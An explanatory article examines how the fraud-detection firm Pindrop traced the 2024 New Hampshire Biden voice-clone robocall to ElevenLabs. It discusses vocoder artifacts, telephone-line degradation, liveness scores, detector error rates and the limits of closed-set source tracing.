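# How Pindrop traced the 2024 Biden robocall to ElevenLabs

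## The robocall, voice cloning and the company that analysed the recording

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, in which President Joe Biden seemed to ask them not to vote. Biden had nothing to do with it. The voice was a voice clone, a synthetic voice that imitates a particular person using samples of their speech. Four days later Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection to call centres, announced that the recording was probably made with the text-to-speech (TTS) engine of the startup ElevenLabs, "or a TTS system using similar components". A TTS engine turns written text into spoken audio. The man who made the recording later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs.

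Pindrop had only a 39-second recording of a phone call to work from. How much an analyst can learn from such a recording depends on how the engine generates a voice and how much of its trace in the audio survives the phone line.

### The call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for organising the calls. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) states that a calling company had placed 9,581 of them by 7:12 p.m. The firm whose equipment carried the calls provided this figure in response to a subpoena. A month after the primary, the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) still gave only a range of 5,000 to 25,000 recipients.

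The message began by reminding voters of the coming primary and complaining that Republicans were pushing nonpartisan and Democratic voters to take part in theirs. "What a bunch of malarkey," the voice added, using one of Biden's favourite phrases. It then asked voters to save their vote for November, claiming that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," it said. The message falsely implied that people could vote in only one of the two elections. The state attorney general's office corrected this the next day in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024).

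The recording ended with two ways to get off the calling list, pressing two or calling a phone number. The cloned voice spoke everything except the last sentence, which gave the number and had been added by the calling company with Kramer's permission. A complete recording of the call therefore ends in a different voice, which complicates analysing the whole recording with a detector.

The same number appeared on recipients' caller ID. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had no part in the calls. She was treasurer of a committee with the opposite aim, which was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. The first puzzled stranger rang her at about 6:17 p.m., and she had received ten more calls by around eight. Because the caller ID was false, investigators had to trace the calls through phone companies' records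 to find the real caller. Those records could identify who had placed the calls but not what software had produced the voice, and at first the only public clue to the software was the sound of the recording.

The main dates are these:

- 21 January: The calls go out.
- 22 January: News outlets report them, with NBC News first, according to CBS News' *Fake Biden robocall encourages voters to skip New Hampshire Democratic primary*. The attorney general's office announces that the voice appears to be artificial.
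- 25 January: Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, names ElevenLabs.
- 26 January: Citing an unnamed person, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs has suspended the creator's account.
- 23 February: Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, says publicly that Kramer hired him to make the audio.

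Pindrop thus published its answer about a month before anyone came forward as the maker.

### How software clones a voice

Most text-to-speech engines work in stages. In *Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (2024), Klein, Chen and colleagues at Pindrop distinguish input processing, acoustic modelling and waveform generation. Input processing turns the text into units that a neural network can handle, such as letters or speech sounds. The acoustic model then predicts how the sound should change over time. Its output is often a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other, in which each cell holds the strength of one band at one moment. Cloning typically happens at this stage. A numerical summary of the target's voice is computed from recordings of that person, which are easy to find for a president. The acoustic model receives this summary along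 with the text and shapes its prediction to match the voice.

A spectrogram holds perhaps eighty strength values for each moment and leaves out how the individual waves line up. The vocoder, the last part of the engine, has to make up the missing detail as it writes the waveform, the string of numbers that a loudspeaker can play. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect the traces this step leaves. Most systems for faking voices contain a neural vocoder, so signs of one in a recording suggest that the speech may be synthetic. Some engines, including VITS and Bark, combine the acoustic model and the vocoder in one system, though, and Klein and colleagues gave both parts the same label in those cases.

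Voice conversion, or speech-to-speech, starts from a recording of someone speaking the message, not from text. The software changes the voice but keeps the words and much of the timing and intonation. An actor with a passable Biden impression could have made the robocall that way. According to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), many voice conversion systems also end in a vocoder and may show similar traces. A vocoder's trace alone therefore cannot show whether the maker typed or spoke the message. Balasubramaniyan wrote that before Pindrop looked for a particular engine, it had determined that the robocall was made from text.

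The best-understood traces arise when a vocoder stretches a spectrogram into a waveform. A spectrogram may have fewer than a hundred columns for each second of speech, while the waveform needs tens of thousands of values. Many vocoders produce the extra values with layers called transposed convolutions. A layer with stride *s* puts *s* − 1 zeros between neighbouring input values, then slides a short list of learned weights, the kernel, over the result to fill in the gaps.

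If the stride *s* is 2 and the layer's input is a constant *c*, every second value the kernel is applied to is zero, so the even-numbered outputs depend on one half of the kernel's weights and the odd-numbered outputs on the other half. If the weights in the two halves add up to *a* and *b*, the output alternates between *ca* and *cb*. Unless *a* and *b* are equal, the constant input produces a ripple with a fixed period, which is a tone. With a larger stride, the ripple repeats every *s* outputs, so tones can appear at multiples of the layer's input rate.

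Training can weaken these tones, but it does not create them. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) describes "tonal artifacts" in MelGAN, a vocoder with transposed convolutions, when the network had been initialised but not yet trained. The tones can also remain in finished systems. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) shows narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in the average spectrum of 200 recordings from CosyVoice2, a more recent TTS engine. The peaks fit an analysis of how upsampling works in the engine's decoder, which generates the waveform.

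An acoustic model leaves traces that are harder to see on a chart, such as the way it smooths pitch or times pauses. Klein and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise both acoustic models and vocoders. On a collection of modern engines, the classifiers were less accurate at recognising acoustic models, partly because they confused engines that produced similar voices.

Tracing depends on the marks recurring from one sentence to the next. Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints*, average each recording's spectrum over time and subtract the spectrum of a filtered copy. They then average the remainders over many recordings from one system to get a pattern typical of that system. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, plotted the same sentence from ten speech generators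 and got a visibly different spectral profile for each. They also generated ten sentences ten times each, using new random seeds. Their software's accuracy in identifying the source dropped by 6 per cent for one generator, 2 per cent for another and hardly at all for the rest.

### What a telephone line does to the traces

All of that concerns clean audio. A digital signal can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate, and an ordinary telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second. A phone call therefore loses everything above 4,000 Hz, including both CosyVoice2 peaks.

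A cut at 4,000 Hz need not remove every trace. MelGAN stretches its input in four steps, by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2. If it produces 22,050 samples a second, a common rate for vocoders, its second step receives about 689 values a second, and the tones from that step could fall near 689, 1,378, 2,067 and 2,756 Hz. All four would fit through a phone line. These frequencies come from arithmetic rather than measurement. Later layers may blur the tones, speech may cover them, and ElevenLabs' engine may have quite a different design.

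Phone networks may damage a recording in ways that hinder attribution more than the missing high frequencies do. Li and colleagues degraded synthetic speech in ways that listeners mostly could not hear, then tested whether two attribution programs could still name the generator. With noise added above 6,000 Hz, the programs lost at most 2.9 per cent of their correct answers. When the whole signal was rounded more coarsely, to 10 bits per sample, they lost 29.9 and 48.2 per cent. Phone networks also round and compress speech, though by different methods, and add noise of their own. Both programs were trained on undamaged audio, so a tool trained on phone calls might do considerably better.

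Software that only has to tell real speech from fake has the same problem. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a recurring loss of accuracy when detectors trained on clean audio are used on audio that has passed through phone networks, streaming platforms or messaging apps. Compression can greatly reduce accuracy even when the speech still sounds good, according to *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). Across seven transmission and compression conditions, *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* reports nearly constant error rates for measures of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the mouth and throat, which lies well inside the telephone band. A larger set of features was unstable on telephone audio. The first-formant measures are too weak to detect fakes on their own, and the paper recommends using them to explain a verdict.

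When Pindrop analysed the robocall in January 2024, the only files immediately available were recordings of the phone call, which made the work harder, Balasubramaniyan told Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*. In his own post, he wrote that Pindrop reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second to match what people hear on the phone. This step can discard anything added above 4,000 Hz after the audio left the phone line, for instance by a recording device, so that the software does not mistake it for a trace of the engine. It cannot restore what the line removed.

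### Pindrop and the product called Pulse

Balasubramaniyan, Paul Judge and Mustaque Ahamad founded Pindrop, an Atlanta company specialising in phone audio, in 2011. For most of the following years it helped banks, insurers and retailers check that callers were who they claimed to be. In an interview with Paul, in *Industry Corner*, its research director, Nikolay Gaubitch, described two products, Protect, which looks for fraud, and Passport, which authenticates customers. Both help call centres check that they are dealing with the right person. By 2023 voice cloning had also raised the question of whether a caller was human, which Pindrop's researchers had already been working on for several years.

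Pindrop had a commercial interest in deepfake detection when it analysed the robocall. On 20 February, less than four weeks after the blog post, it launched Pulse, a deepfake detector for call centres, and mentioned the robocall in the first paragraph of the press release (Pindrop, 2024). *Pindrop® Pulse for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Gupta, 2024) advertises the company's own figures for the product, which are a detection rate of 99 per cent for known engines and over 90 per cent for unfamiliar ones, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent.

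The case stayed useful to Pindrop. In *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall* (August 2024), Shahbuddin announced a partnership with the robocall-blocking service YouMail and wrote that the two companies' engineers had started on it the day after Pindrop identified the engine. Biometric Update's *Pindrop introduces voice deepfake detection tool, tracks down Harris spoof source*, about a new version of Pulse for media and government, cited the Biden analysis as proof of the company's credentials. In a September 2026 release carried by IT Business Net, *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses*, Pindrop said its customers included 14 of the top 20 banks.

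This is a good reason to want evidence from outside the company, but it doesn't make the analysis wrong. A public mistake about such a widely covered story would have seriously harmed Pindrop.

The launch also made it less clear which product analysed the recording. In his January post, Balasubramaniyan credits a "deepfake detection engine" and never mentions Pulse, even in the version that Pindrop updated in October 2025. The February press release calls Pulse "instrumental" in identifying the TTS engine. Pulse was probably a new commercial name for technology that Pindrop already had, which would make the two accounts compatible. First National Bank of Omaha had been using Pulse in a trial before the launch, and Gupta describes how Pulse works in nearly the same words as the January post, including the term "fakeprint", Pindrop's name for the list of numbers in which its software summarises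 the traces of machine speech. But Pulse was not yet on general sale on 25 January, and Balasubramaniyan's step-by-step description refers only to the unnamed detection engine.

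## How Pindrop judged that the voice was synthetic

Before Pindrop could look for the engine behind the robocall, it had to establish that the voice was synthetic. Balasubramaniyan describes four stages: cleaning the audio, extracting features, cutting it into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds, and scoring each segment. The software is proprietary, so outsiders can follow the steps only as far as he explains them.

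### From the recording to a score

The cleaning stage removed non-speech audio, such as silence, noise and music. This helps because if the fakes in a training collection happen to have shorter silences than the real recordings, a detector can do well on that collection by measuring silences and then fail on other recordings. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft removed silences from their own data partly for this reason (*On Deepfake Voice Detection*, 2025). After cleaning the audio, Pindrop reduced it to the phone line's sampling rate.

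The features were "low-level" and "spectro-temporal", meaning they measured the strength of different frequencies and how it changed from moment to moment. Balasubramaniyan does not list them. When Pindrop launched Pulse, Gupta, its head of product, gave frequency distortions and unnatural pauses as examples of what the software looks for. In NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*, he added that the software works out what vocal tract could have produced a sound. One fraudster's voice would have required a seven-foot neck. Pauses can hardly have mattered much in the robocall analysis if the software had already removed the silences.

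A neural network turned the features into a fakeprint, which Balasubramaniyan calls a "unit-vector low-rank mathematical representation". A unit vector is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, so fakeprints are like arrows of the same length that differ only in direction. To compare two fakeprints, you multiply their matching numbers and add up the products. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Low-rank" probably means that the list is short.

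Training makes a detector of this kind represent human and machine speech as vectors that point in different directions. A last step converts the direction into a score, commonly with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(*w·f* + *b*)), where *f* is the fakeprint and the network has learned the weights *w* and the offset *b*. Balasubramaniyan does not say whether Pindrop uses this formula or how many numbers a fakeprint contains.

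Pindrop's liveness score runs from 0 for synthetic speech to 1 for authentic speech, with a threshold of 0.3. The robocall's score fell below the threshold after the first two seconds and stayed there for the rest of the call. The threshold balances missed fakes against false alarms, and Balasubramaniyan gives no error rates for it. A score of 0.3 does not mean a 30 per cent chance that the speaker is human.

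The higher scores at the start do not necessarily mean that the voice sounded more human. According to Gupta, Pulse needs two seconds of speech to reach its advertised accuracy. *Liveness Detection for Audio Deepfake and Voice Clone Detection*, a submission to a US Federal Trade Commission challenge, describes a system that scores audio in two-second chunks. The submission does not name the company, but it mentions 18 patent applications and training data from over 120 voice systems, which match Pindrop's. A 250-millisecond segment holds only about a syllable, so each of the 155 scores probably drew on earlier speech too. Biometric Update reported that Pindrop's later tool for media organisations produces a score every four seconds.

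The 155 scores share a voice, a phone line and a recording device, so anything that makes real speech look artificial could lower all of them together. The long run of low scores is therefore weaker evidence than the same run from separate tests would be. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing detectors, reports that one detector classified 82 per cent of real speech as fake after enhancement software had processed it.

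The number of segments is also puzzling. At 0.25 seconds each, 155 segments add up to 38.75 seconds, almost the whole 39-second clip. If they lay end to end, the software found only about a quarter of a second of non-speech, which seems too little for a message of several sentences. The segments may have overlapped, though Balasubramaniyan does not mention overlap. If a new segment began roughly every 0.19 seconds, 30 seconds of speech would yield 155. Or the software may have scored the whole clip, including silences.

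He also doesn't say whether the clip included the last sentence, which the calling company had added in another voice. He quotes the instruction to press two, so the clip ran at least that far. If it continued through the phone number, the detector also gave the second voice a low liveness score. That score would be correct if the second voice was synthetic too, but a false alarm if a person had recorded it.

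### The phrases that scored as most artificial

Pindrop also plotted the strength of the artificial traces throughout the call. Balasubramaniyan picks out four phrases and offers two explanations. Some are rich in fricatives, hissing or buzzing sounds such as "f", "s", "v" and "z" made by forcing air through a narrow gap. Others are phrases Biden was unlikely ever to have said. The table adds a count of the fricatives in each phrase as Americans usually pronounce it.

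| Phrase | Artificial traces | Balasubramaniyan's explanation | Fricatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New Hampshire presidential preference primary" | Strong | Rich in fricatives | 6 in 5 words |
| "Your vote makes a difference in November" | Strong | Rich in fricatives | 5 in 7 words |
| "If you would like to be removed from future calls, please press two now" | Strong | Biden is unlikely to have said it | 7 in 14 words |
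| "What a bunch of malarkey" | Weak | Biden says it a lot | 1 in 5 words |

The count shows that these examples cannot separate the two explanations, because the sentence about future calls, meant to illustrate unfamiliar wording, is also full of fricatives, while "What a bunch of malarkey," meant to illustrate familiar wording, has almost none. Fricatives alone could account for all four results. Balasubramaniyan offered both explanations after seeing the scores and reports no test of either. Pindrop could have tested them by having an engine speak many familiar and unfamiliar sentences in Biden's voice, varying the number of fricatives independently.

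The familiarity explanation is weaker. The fakeprint separates machine speech from "generic human speech", so it should contain nothing about Biden's habits. Familiarity might still matter if the recordings used to make the clone included the phrase, since the engine could then imitate it more closely, but Pindrop did not have those recordings.

Later research gives the fricative explanation some support. Sivaraman, Tak and Khoury (2025), in *Investigating voiced and unvoiced regions of speech for audio deepfake detection*, trained one detector on voiced sounds, which are periodic, like vowels, and another on unvoiced, noise-like sounds such as "f" and "s". The unvoiced sounds were more informative, probably because speech engines reproduce subtle noise poorly. Khoury is Pindrop's head of research, so the support isn't independent, but the experiment used 52 speech generators and tested the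 detectors on generators absent from their training data.

Other findings are less consistent. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) found that the speech sounds a detector relied on varied with the system that had generated the speech. The differences were large for "s" and "f", but larger for several vowels. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), which compares a recording with a profile of the supposed speaker, reported an average error rate of 36.2 per cent using fricatives alone and 23.6 per cent using all sounds together. *Detection of voice conversion spoofing attacks using voiced speech* (Sankar, De Leon and Roedig, 2022) found that converted voices differed most from real speech in voiced sounds below 4,000 Hz.

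A phone line preserves only that frequency range. Much of the energy in an "s" lies above it, so the robocall had lost part of the evidence that makes fricatives useful in clean recordings. Enough of that evidence may have remained, but nobody has shown that for this call. Balasubramaniyan presented explainability as a strength of Pindrop's system, but two months later Gaubitch, the company's research director, told Paul that explaining why a detector flags something was still an open research problem.

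### What a flag is worth

At launch, Pindrop said that Pulse detected 99 per cent of synthetic speech from known engines, with less than 1 per cent false positives. These figures are hard for outsiders to check. Gupta mentions a test collection of 20 million samples, but it is private. *Enterprise Audio Deepfake Detection*, a more recent Pindrop product page, bases the 99 per cent figure on ASVspoof 5, a public dataset, and counts 32 engines in it.

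The Federal Trade Commission submission reports a less favourable result, an average equal error rate of 4.02 per cent across 17 public and internal benchmarks. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the percentage of fakes a detector misses equals the percentage of real recordings it wrongly flags. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 per cent makes the detector miss more fakes, so a system with this average cannot have detected 99 per cent of fakes on every benchmark at that rate.

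Even if the launch figures are right, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 99 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real calls would flag 99 fakes and 999 of the 99,900 real calls. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or about 9 per cent, would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) therefore argues that evaluations should report the share of flags that are correct at a stated frequency of attacks.

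For the robocall, Pindrop was instead checking one recording that the attorney general's office had already described as apparently artificial. If a call is as likely to be fake as real before the test, the same detector's flag is right 99 per cent of the time. In both cases a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by 99, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, but the odds start at 1 to 999 in the call centre and 1 to 1 for the suspicious recording.

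False positives therefore matter a great deal, but some of Pindrop's published tests do not measure them. Khoury (2024), in *Accurately Detect Deepfakes from OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, ran Pulse on 10,000 samples from OpenAI text-to-speech models that it had not been trained on. Pulse detected 98.23 per cent, missed 0.14 per cent and gave inconclusive results for the rest. But all the samples were synthetic, so a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100 per cent.

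### Tests with real and fake speech

NPR ran a small outside test in April 2024. It sent 84 clips of five to eight seconds to three companies. About half came from radio stories by three of its reporters, and the rest were clones of the same reporters speaking the same words, made with software from the company PlayHT. The results were far apart:

- **Pindrop** got all but three clips right.
- **AI or Not** got about half wrong and missed most of the fakes. After learning which software NPR had used, the company released an update that caught most of them but flagged more real voices.
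- **AI Voice Detector** got 20 wrong when any score of 60 per cent or more counted as fake. The company then changed how it interpreted the scores, which left five wrong answers and 32 inconclusive ones.

NPR cautioned that this was not a formal test. It was still a good result for Pindrop, especially as *Pindrop® Pulse Excels in NPR Deepfake Detection Study* (Khoury, 2024) reports that Pulse had not been trained on PlayHT's software. Khoury also reports that all three errors were real voices flagged as fake. With about 42 real clips, that is a false positive rate of roughly 7 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, three or more false alarms would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests, though clips from only three speakers are not fully independent.

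Khoury argues that these errors are not a security threat because a genuine customer can prove their identity another way. That makes sense for a bank, but when a detector calls a politician's real words fake, the politician has no similar way to prove they are real.

A larger benchmark from 2026 found a similar rate. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them real, and keeps the correct labels private. In the June release, Pindrop classified 95.05 per cent of the clips correctly, with 6.2 per cent false positives and 3.7 per cent missed fakes, and ranked fourth of 16 systems. By October its score was unchanged but it ranked 13th of 28, according to Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for a competitor, but their figures for Pindrop match those Podonos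 published.

At these rates, the call centre's 100,000 calls would produce about 96 correct flags and 6,200 false alarms, so under 2 per cent of the flags would be correct. If the recording was as likely to be synthetic as real before the test, a flag would still be right about 94 per cent of the time. That is good evidence, though noticeably weaker than the launch figures imply. However, the clips average less than five seconds, and a 39-second recording gives a detector much more audio to analyse.

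Fakes found in circulation are harder to detect. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on older test sets did little better than chance, and one did worse. The best commercial audio detector reached 89 per cent accuracy. Pindrop was among the companies that took part, but the results are anonymous. The 89 per cent figure may be too high, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors' output to label some clips as fake.

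None of these tests used actual phone calls. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* reports that one system's equal error rate rose from 9.5 per cent to 23.5 per cent when the compression did not match its training data. Delgado and colleagues came closest to the robocall's conditions. They had 80 people play customers and fraudsters in calls to a call centre, with fake speech from ten text-to-speech engines, and tested three detectors on the recordings. With false alarms fixed at 1 per cent, the best detector caught 89.4 per cent of the fakes that callers had fed directly into the phone, much as a robocall system does. For fakes played through a loudspeaker, the best overall system caught 76.3 per cent. Training on speech that had passed through real calls helped more than using a much larger model. This could favour Pindrop, which has specialised in phone audio for years.

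Missing a tenth of fakes hardly affects how reliable the software's flags are. If it detects 89.4 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real voices, a flag on a recording that is equally likely to be real or synthetic is right almost 99 per cent of the time. The reliability of the robocall flag therefore depends mostly on how often Pindrop's software flags real people on the phone. Podonos has released versions of its clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, but nobody had published results for those versions when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote their report.

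## How the recording was matched to ElevenLabs

After finding that the voice was synthetic, Pindrop tried to identify the software that had produced it, a task researchers call source tracing. NBC News had called it nearly impossible to pin down the program, and Balasubramaniyan presented Pindrop's next two steps as an answer to that claim. Pindrop first judged that the maker had typed the message rather than spoken it. It then compared the recording's fakeprint with 122 TTS engines and reported a 99 per cent likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

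### Typed or spoken

Pindrop first ruled out voice conversion, in which a program changes an impersonator's speech into Biden's voice. Balasubramaniyan gives no evidence or confidence figure for this conclusion. A mistake here would have mattered because Pindrop then compared the recording only with text-to-speech engines.

In the closest published test, from July 2024, Klein and colleagues trained several networks to distinguish real speech, converted speech and speech generated from text. The best network was right 99.9 per cent of the time and the worst 77.5 per cent. All the recordings came from a 2019 collection, because the paper's newer collection contained no converted speech. The test shows that text and speech input can leave different traces, but not how reliably anyone could tell them apart in a phone call made with a 2024 engine.

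### What "similar components" means

Naming ElevenLabs correctly is less impressive than the 1 in 122 odds of picking the right engine at random suggest, because ElevenLabs was a much more likely candidate than most. Siwei Lyu, who heads a media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, told Fortune (2024) that ElevenLabs' classifier is among the first he checks because the company's software is so widely used. An expert might therefore have guessed ElevenLabs without any analysis.

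The 99 per cent could be the software's confidence about this recording or its accuracy on test recordings from known engines. Balasubramaniyan writes that Pindrop guarded against overfitting and bias by "following research best practices", but doesn't describe them. Pindrop also hasn't published an error rate for the comparison. The most useful figure would be how often the software wrongly attributes another engine's clip to ElevenLabs.

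The qualification about similar components matters because new systems often reuse existing building blocks, as a Pindrop engineer explains in Klein (2024), *Research on Audio Deepfake Source Tracing Accepted*. Pindrop therefore tries to recognise the acoustic model, which plans the sound, and the vocoder, which produces the waveform. If two products contain the same vocoder, its traces can't show which product made a recording.

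Pindrop ran into this problem six months after the robocall, when it analysed a parody video with a cloned voice of Vice President Kamala Harris and traced the voice to TorToise, a free TTS system. In *VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions*, Neeraj Gupta (2024) acknowledged that the maker might have run TorToise directly or used a commercial service built on it. His team found one website that offered an imitation of Harris and seemed to use TorToise. Yet in the same post he claims that every voice cloning system leaves a unique trace, and he repeats the ElevenLabs result without the same qualification.

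Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) report an extreme case of such a mix-up in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*. They tested their software on clips from Veena, a text-to-speech system that was missing from its training data. The software attributed 99.7 per cent of the clips to a version of Orpheus, a different system that was in the training data. Both systems are built on the same language model, Llama 3B, so the correct attribution would have been "Orpheus or a system using similar components".

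The same experiments suggest that an engine's family is easier to recognise than the exact engine. The software named the family correctly about 99 per cent of the time, but the exact engine only 87 to 88 per cent of the time. Pindrop's qualified wording fits this pattern.

### How a closed list can produce 99 per cent

Closed-set source tracing software picks the best match from a list of engines, on the assumption that the true engine is on the list. Open-set software can also return "none of these", so a high percentage means something very different in the two cases.

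Suppose a program knows three engines and scores how well a clip fits each of them. The scores are 6, 1 and 0. A standard formula called softmax turns them into percentages by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

*p*₁ = *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7 + 1) = 99.1 per cent

The three percentages always add up to 100, so no part of the total can go to a fourth engine. If an unlisted engine made the clip and its output resembled the first engine's, the program could still produce these scores and report 99.1 per cent for the first.

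Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the scores, so it doesn't measure how good the best match is. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 give 99.1 per cent too, although each is ten points lower. A longer list of engines requires a larger gap but doesn't solve the problem. With 122 engines, if all the others tied, the top score would need to be about 9.4 points ahead to reach 99 per cent. Softmax would still assign no probability to an engine missing from the list.

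The robocall analysis may have avoided the risk shown in this example. Pindrop's formula, which the company has not disclosed, may have allowed the software to reject every engine on the list.

However, the risk is real in working systems. *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (Klein, Tak and Khoury, 2025) tested two versions of a network trained on 24 types of TTS system. A clip was classed as coming from a known system if its highest softmax percentage reached a threshold, which was set so that 95 per cent of clips from known systems passed. With the first version, 72.9 per cent of clips from unknown systems also passed. With the second, which compared clips by the angle between vectors, only 14.0 per cent did. Both versions identified the right system for about 94 per cent of clips from known systems.

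Pindrop's fakeprints also differ only in direction. Its 99 per cent figure would be better evidence if its matching software resembled the second version rather than the first, but Balasubramaniyan does not describe the matching in enough detail to tell whether it did.

*Dual-Branch Gated Fusion for Open-Set Audio Deepfake Source Tracing* (Khan, Uddin and Malik, 2026) reports an even starker failure. One configuration correctly attributed 96.1 per cent of clips from known systems, but at the same kind of threshold it also accepted 96.2 per cent of clips from unknown systems as known. A classifier can therefore score well on a closed list of engines while having almost no ability to detect that a clip came from an engine outside the list.

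### The first published account of Pindrop's method

The 2024 paper by Klein and colleagues is the first published account of Pindrop's approach to source tracing. It appeared about six months after the robocall analysis. Klein wrote that the research had progressed in the meantime, so the software used in January may have worked differently.

The main test used clips from 52 modern TTS systems, which the researchers sorted by acoustic model and vocoder. There were 13 acoustic models, none of them from ElevenLabs. The paper reports the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of clips assigned to a category that really belong there, and recall is the share of the category's clips that the software finds. The formula is

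F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A network with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent gets an F1 score of about 64 per cent, below the simple average of 70 per cent. The researchers calculated a score for each category and averaged the results, so rare categories counted as much as common ones.

The best network, which they had trained specifically for the task, scored 82.3 per cent for the acoustic model and 93.3 per cent for the vocoder. They also tried a method that needed less computation. They froze three networks already trained to tell real speech from fake, and trained a small classifier on each network's embeddings. These classifiers scored only 12.0 to 31.5 per cent for the acoustic model and 26.5 to 40.2 per cent for the vocoder.

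The method that needed less computation did badly because a detector that only has to separate real from fake can work without capturing the differences between fakes. One of the three detectors had learned to place all fakes close together, which helps with detection but makes it harder to identify the engine, and its classifier had the lowest score.

Balasubramaniyan says that a fakeprint preserves what separates machine speech from human speech, and that Pindrop used fakeprints to identify the engine behind the robocall. That sounds more like the paper's simpler method than its better one. But Pindrop may also have trained its fakeprints to tell engines apart, and its commercial detector was trained on far more data than the detectors in the paper.

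The less resource-intensive method had done much better on the 2019 collection, identifying the type of acoustic model with up to 92.6 per cent accuracy. But those categories were broad, such as "RNN related", and the systems were old. Klein's post about the paper calls the method's accuracy competitive but gives results only for the 2019 collection, leaving out its poor results with modern engines.

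Even the best network confused engines that shared a voice. It correctly identified only 26 per cent of the clips made with FastPitch, an acoustic model, and attributed 38 per cent to a version of another model, Tacotron2. Many clips from the two models had similar voices, and the researchers concluded that the network had partly learned to recognise voices instead of engines.

### Unknown engines and familiar voices

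In 2025 Klein and colleagues measured this problem with 43 systems that were absent from the training data. Their best network used a score based on all the softmax percentages, rather than the highest alone, to measure how strongly they favoured a single system. They had also trained it on extra synthetic speech, including clips rebuilt with several vocoders, to teach it what an unfamiliar system can look like.

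With the threshold again set to accept 95 per cent of clips from known systems, the network accepted 8.3 per cent of clips from the unknown ones. Six of the 43 unknown systems were trained on recordings of a single person whose voice was also used to train a known system. The network accepted 48.5 per cent of clips from those six, compared with 1.7 per cent from the other 37.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the system is a known one by about 11 (95 divided by 8.3). The factor is about 56 without a shared voice but only 2 with one, so an acceptance is weak evidence when there is a shared voice.

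Other researchers have found the same dependence on voices. In *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which the F1 score for source tracing fell from about 99 to 74 per cent when every clip had the same speaker. In their own tests, a classifier trained to separate two systems with the same architecture and training data did no better than chance.

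This suggests a particular difficulty with Biden, though that is an inference nobody has tested on the robocall. People have cloned his voice many times, often from the same public speeches. If Pindrop's collection contained many Biden clones from ElevenLabs and few from other engines, its software could have learned to associate the voice itself with ElevenLabs. It might then have matched a Biden clone from an unfamiliar engine to ElevenLabs too.

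The effect could also be much smaller than in the 2025 experiment. The six difficult systems were trained on one person's recordings, while a cloning engine is usually trained on many people's recordings and then imitates a new voice from a sample. Pindrop has not said whether its collection included any Biden clones. It could settle the question by cloning Biden's voice with many engines, leaving some engines out of its software's training, and publishing how often the software attributes those engines' clones to ElevenLabs.

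### What newer systems can do

Software has become better at recognising text-to-speech engines and at noticing unfamiliar ones. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) identified 110 known classes of text-to-speech system with 99.76 per cent accuracy. With a threshold meant to catch 95 per cent of clips from unknown systems, their software wrongly labelled 2.04 per cent of clips from known systems as unknown. That error rate rose to 9.59 per cent when the researchers treated closely related versions as separate systems.

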